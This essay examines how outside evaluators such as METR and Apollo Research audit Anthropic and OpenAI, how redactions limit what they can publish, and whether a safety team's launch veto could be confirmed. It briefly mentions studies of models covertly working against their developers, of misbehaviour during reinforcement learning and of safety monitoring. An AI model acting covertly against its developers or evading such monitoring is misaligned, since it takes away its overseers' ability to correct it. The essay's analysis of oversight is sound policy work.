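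Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) includes METR's list of this access. The interviews covered many agreed subjects but not particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

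METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions did depend on the redacted material, and it conceded that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than it would like.

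ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and its monitoring more thorough by then. In August Anthropic reported that it was below the threshold, but METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data and estimated that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Ajeya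 Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged this in its latest share filing.

An evaluator checking a veto would need the same freedom to contradict the company about whether it had reached a threshold it set for itself. But METR was studying the speed of research, not launch decisions, and only a few dates in its report bear directly on launches. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When METR published on 5 November, Anthropic had kept one finished model from the public for more than three months. It may never have intended to sell that model. But Amodei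 later wrote that Anthropic had pushed back some launches, and an evaluator who knows when each model was finished could ask which of them had a planned launch date.

A separate arrangement might allow such questions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic has the final say on whether something falls within the agreed categories (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), though METR can always state what access it had.

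"Practices" could well include how Anthropic decides to launch a model. The agreement excludes customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information, meaning confidential communications with lawyers. The privilege exclusion matters most for a veto claim, because a company could route safety recommendations through its lawyers and then treat them as privileged. If privilege keeps METR from seeing most of Anthropic's launch records, METR should say so.

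### What redaction rights do to the evidence

A company can have the right to suppress an evaluator's findings without using it. On 20 October METR published a review, written under older terms, of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaving models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information missing from the public version of the report.

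METR has both disagreed and agreed with Anthropic, which makes its judgement more believable when it can't show its evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." But METR (2025) found that Anthropic had good reasons, on balance, for the redactions in an earlier risk report.

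To judge how much to discount a finding, readers need to know how redactions affected it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November it had to say almost the opposite. Every evaluator should publish such a statement, since it takes one sentence and reveals no secrets.

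Some evaluators can't publish anything without the company's permission, including those in the lowest of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio. Outsiders may then have to interpret silence. In the made-up example of companies that announce a safety delay, an outside confirmation of a refusal raised the chance of a real veto from 57% to 93%. If an evaluator checks and publishes no confirmation, the chance falls to about 41%. Outsiders can make that adjustment only if they know the evaluator checked, so companies should announce each engagement, and the question it will address, before the work begins.

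### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Speaks to approved staff, and can publish what they say only under certain conditions |
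| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed only in outline |
| Transluce, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

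OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

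The rule about staff conversations matters most for a veto claim. Suppose a safety researcher tells Apollo that she advised against a launch on 3 May and that an executive overruled her. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from a dated document. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might still not know what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

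There is a reasonable case for the rule, since a single employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. An attestation is also useful evidence, because an executive who signs a false one leaves a record that regulators can use. But the rule gives the company a say over testimony that would contradict it. NPR reports that Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches it. Anyone who wants to describe an overruled objection must therefore accept that the company will hear about the conversation. A fairer version would let Apollo publish an account that two employees had given separately, without naming them.

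Transluce may come closest to studying launch decisions, because its second assessment with OpenAI is the only planned study that addresses them directly. The two intend to run it for about eight weeks in early 2027, and it would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. If Transluce received the dates of the results, the recommendation and the decision for a few launches, it could establish the order of events, which is unclear from OpenAI's system cards. It should also ask for the planned dates.

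The limit on publishing results about internal models could keep successful vetoes out of this study's findings. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so it would count as an internal model. If the limit also applies to the second assessment, Transluce could report only on models that passed OpenAI's review.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes, as did the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, that they fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complains that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

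OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet. According to ITPro, it also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence. The critics are right that a six-week study with a fixed subject is not the employee-like access OpenAI pledged, but the agreements are still a real improvement on outside testing just before a launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but he considers all four agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. For checking a veto, the missing Slack messages are probably the most serious gap, because a product manager would have complained about a delay there.

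### Which level of audit could confirm a veto

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more and are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

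An AAL-1 audit could confirm when an evaluator received a model and delivered its results, but not who won an argument over the launch. An AAL-2 audit could confirm a past refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company makes decisions and to interview its staff, with access in proportion to the level of the audit. If a dated objection, a product manager's complaint and three private interviews all described the same disagreement, the company could have faked that evidence only by staging the disagreement. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule that out, but staging it would require several people to lie consistently and keep quiet afterwards.

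No audit could fully confirm that a team can delay launches, because that depends on what executives would do next time. The best evidence would be several confirmed refusals, including at least one when a rival was about to launch. Even then, the company could change its policy a month later. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding that a team holds a veto should lapse when the company rewrites its safety framework or replaces the person who held the veto.

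The auditor's independence matters as much as the level. Staff at METR and Apollo Research helped write the paper, and both organisations could get more work if companies adopted the proposal, but the paper also recommends rules that would constrain such organisations. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet.

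### Trade secrets, frank advice and the incentive to block

Companies have good reasons to keep some information about models secret. McCandlish's argument is strong for methods that make research faster, but much weaker for the disclosures proposed here. A rival gains almost nothing from learning in July that a company had planned to launch in May, or that its safety team objected on 20 April. The company can describe a dangerous finding as "biology" without explaining it. The counts reveal slightly more, because a company that reviews only two flagship models a year can't report one refusal without hinting at which model it was, but it could publish them a year late.

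A more serious objection is that disclosure would discourage frank advice. If safety staff expect outsiders to read their recommendations, they may word them with lawyers in mind, raise doubts by phone, or decide that a doubt isn't worth recording. Executives might encourage this. The record would then show less disagreement because the arguments were happening elsewhere.

Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish its reviews of newly approved types of drug, including disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of several agency scientists. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed to the head of the agency and lost. The FDA published the memos from the dispute, so anyone can read who objected, why, and who overruled them.

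Unger knew that the public would probably read his objections, and he put them in writing anyway. But one case can't show how many other reviewers softened their advice. FDA scientists also have civil service protections, whereas OpenAI's safety researchers have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs. AI companies could reduce the risk of softened advice by publishing only the outcome and date of each recommendation and letting an evaluator read the rest. The evaluator could also interview staff in private, as METR proposed in October, and ask whether they had left any objection out of the file.

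The third objection is that publishing refusals would reward safety teams for blocking launches. If journalists and recruits admired companies for refusing launches, executives would have a reason to want some refusals, and the safety team could supply them by rejecting models that were already late. A sincere team might also become too cautious, since the public blames it for a dangerous launch but rarely notices when a useful model is needlessly delayed.

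Outsiders can check whether a delay mattered by asking what changed between the safety team's refusal and the launch. Suppose two companies each delay four of ten launches on their safety teams' advice. At one, engineers cut the rate of dangerous help from 8% to under 1% in three of the four cases before the launch. At the other, the models that launched scored the same as the ones the team had refused. Either the second company's team was blocking for show or the executives launched without fixing anything. A company that publishes counts of delayed launches should also publish the test scores before and after each delay, and let an evaluator rerun the tests on both versions.
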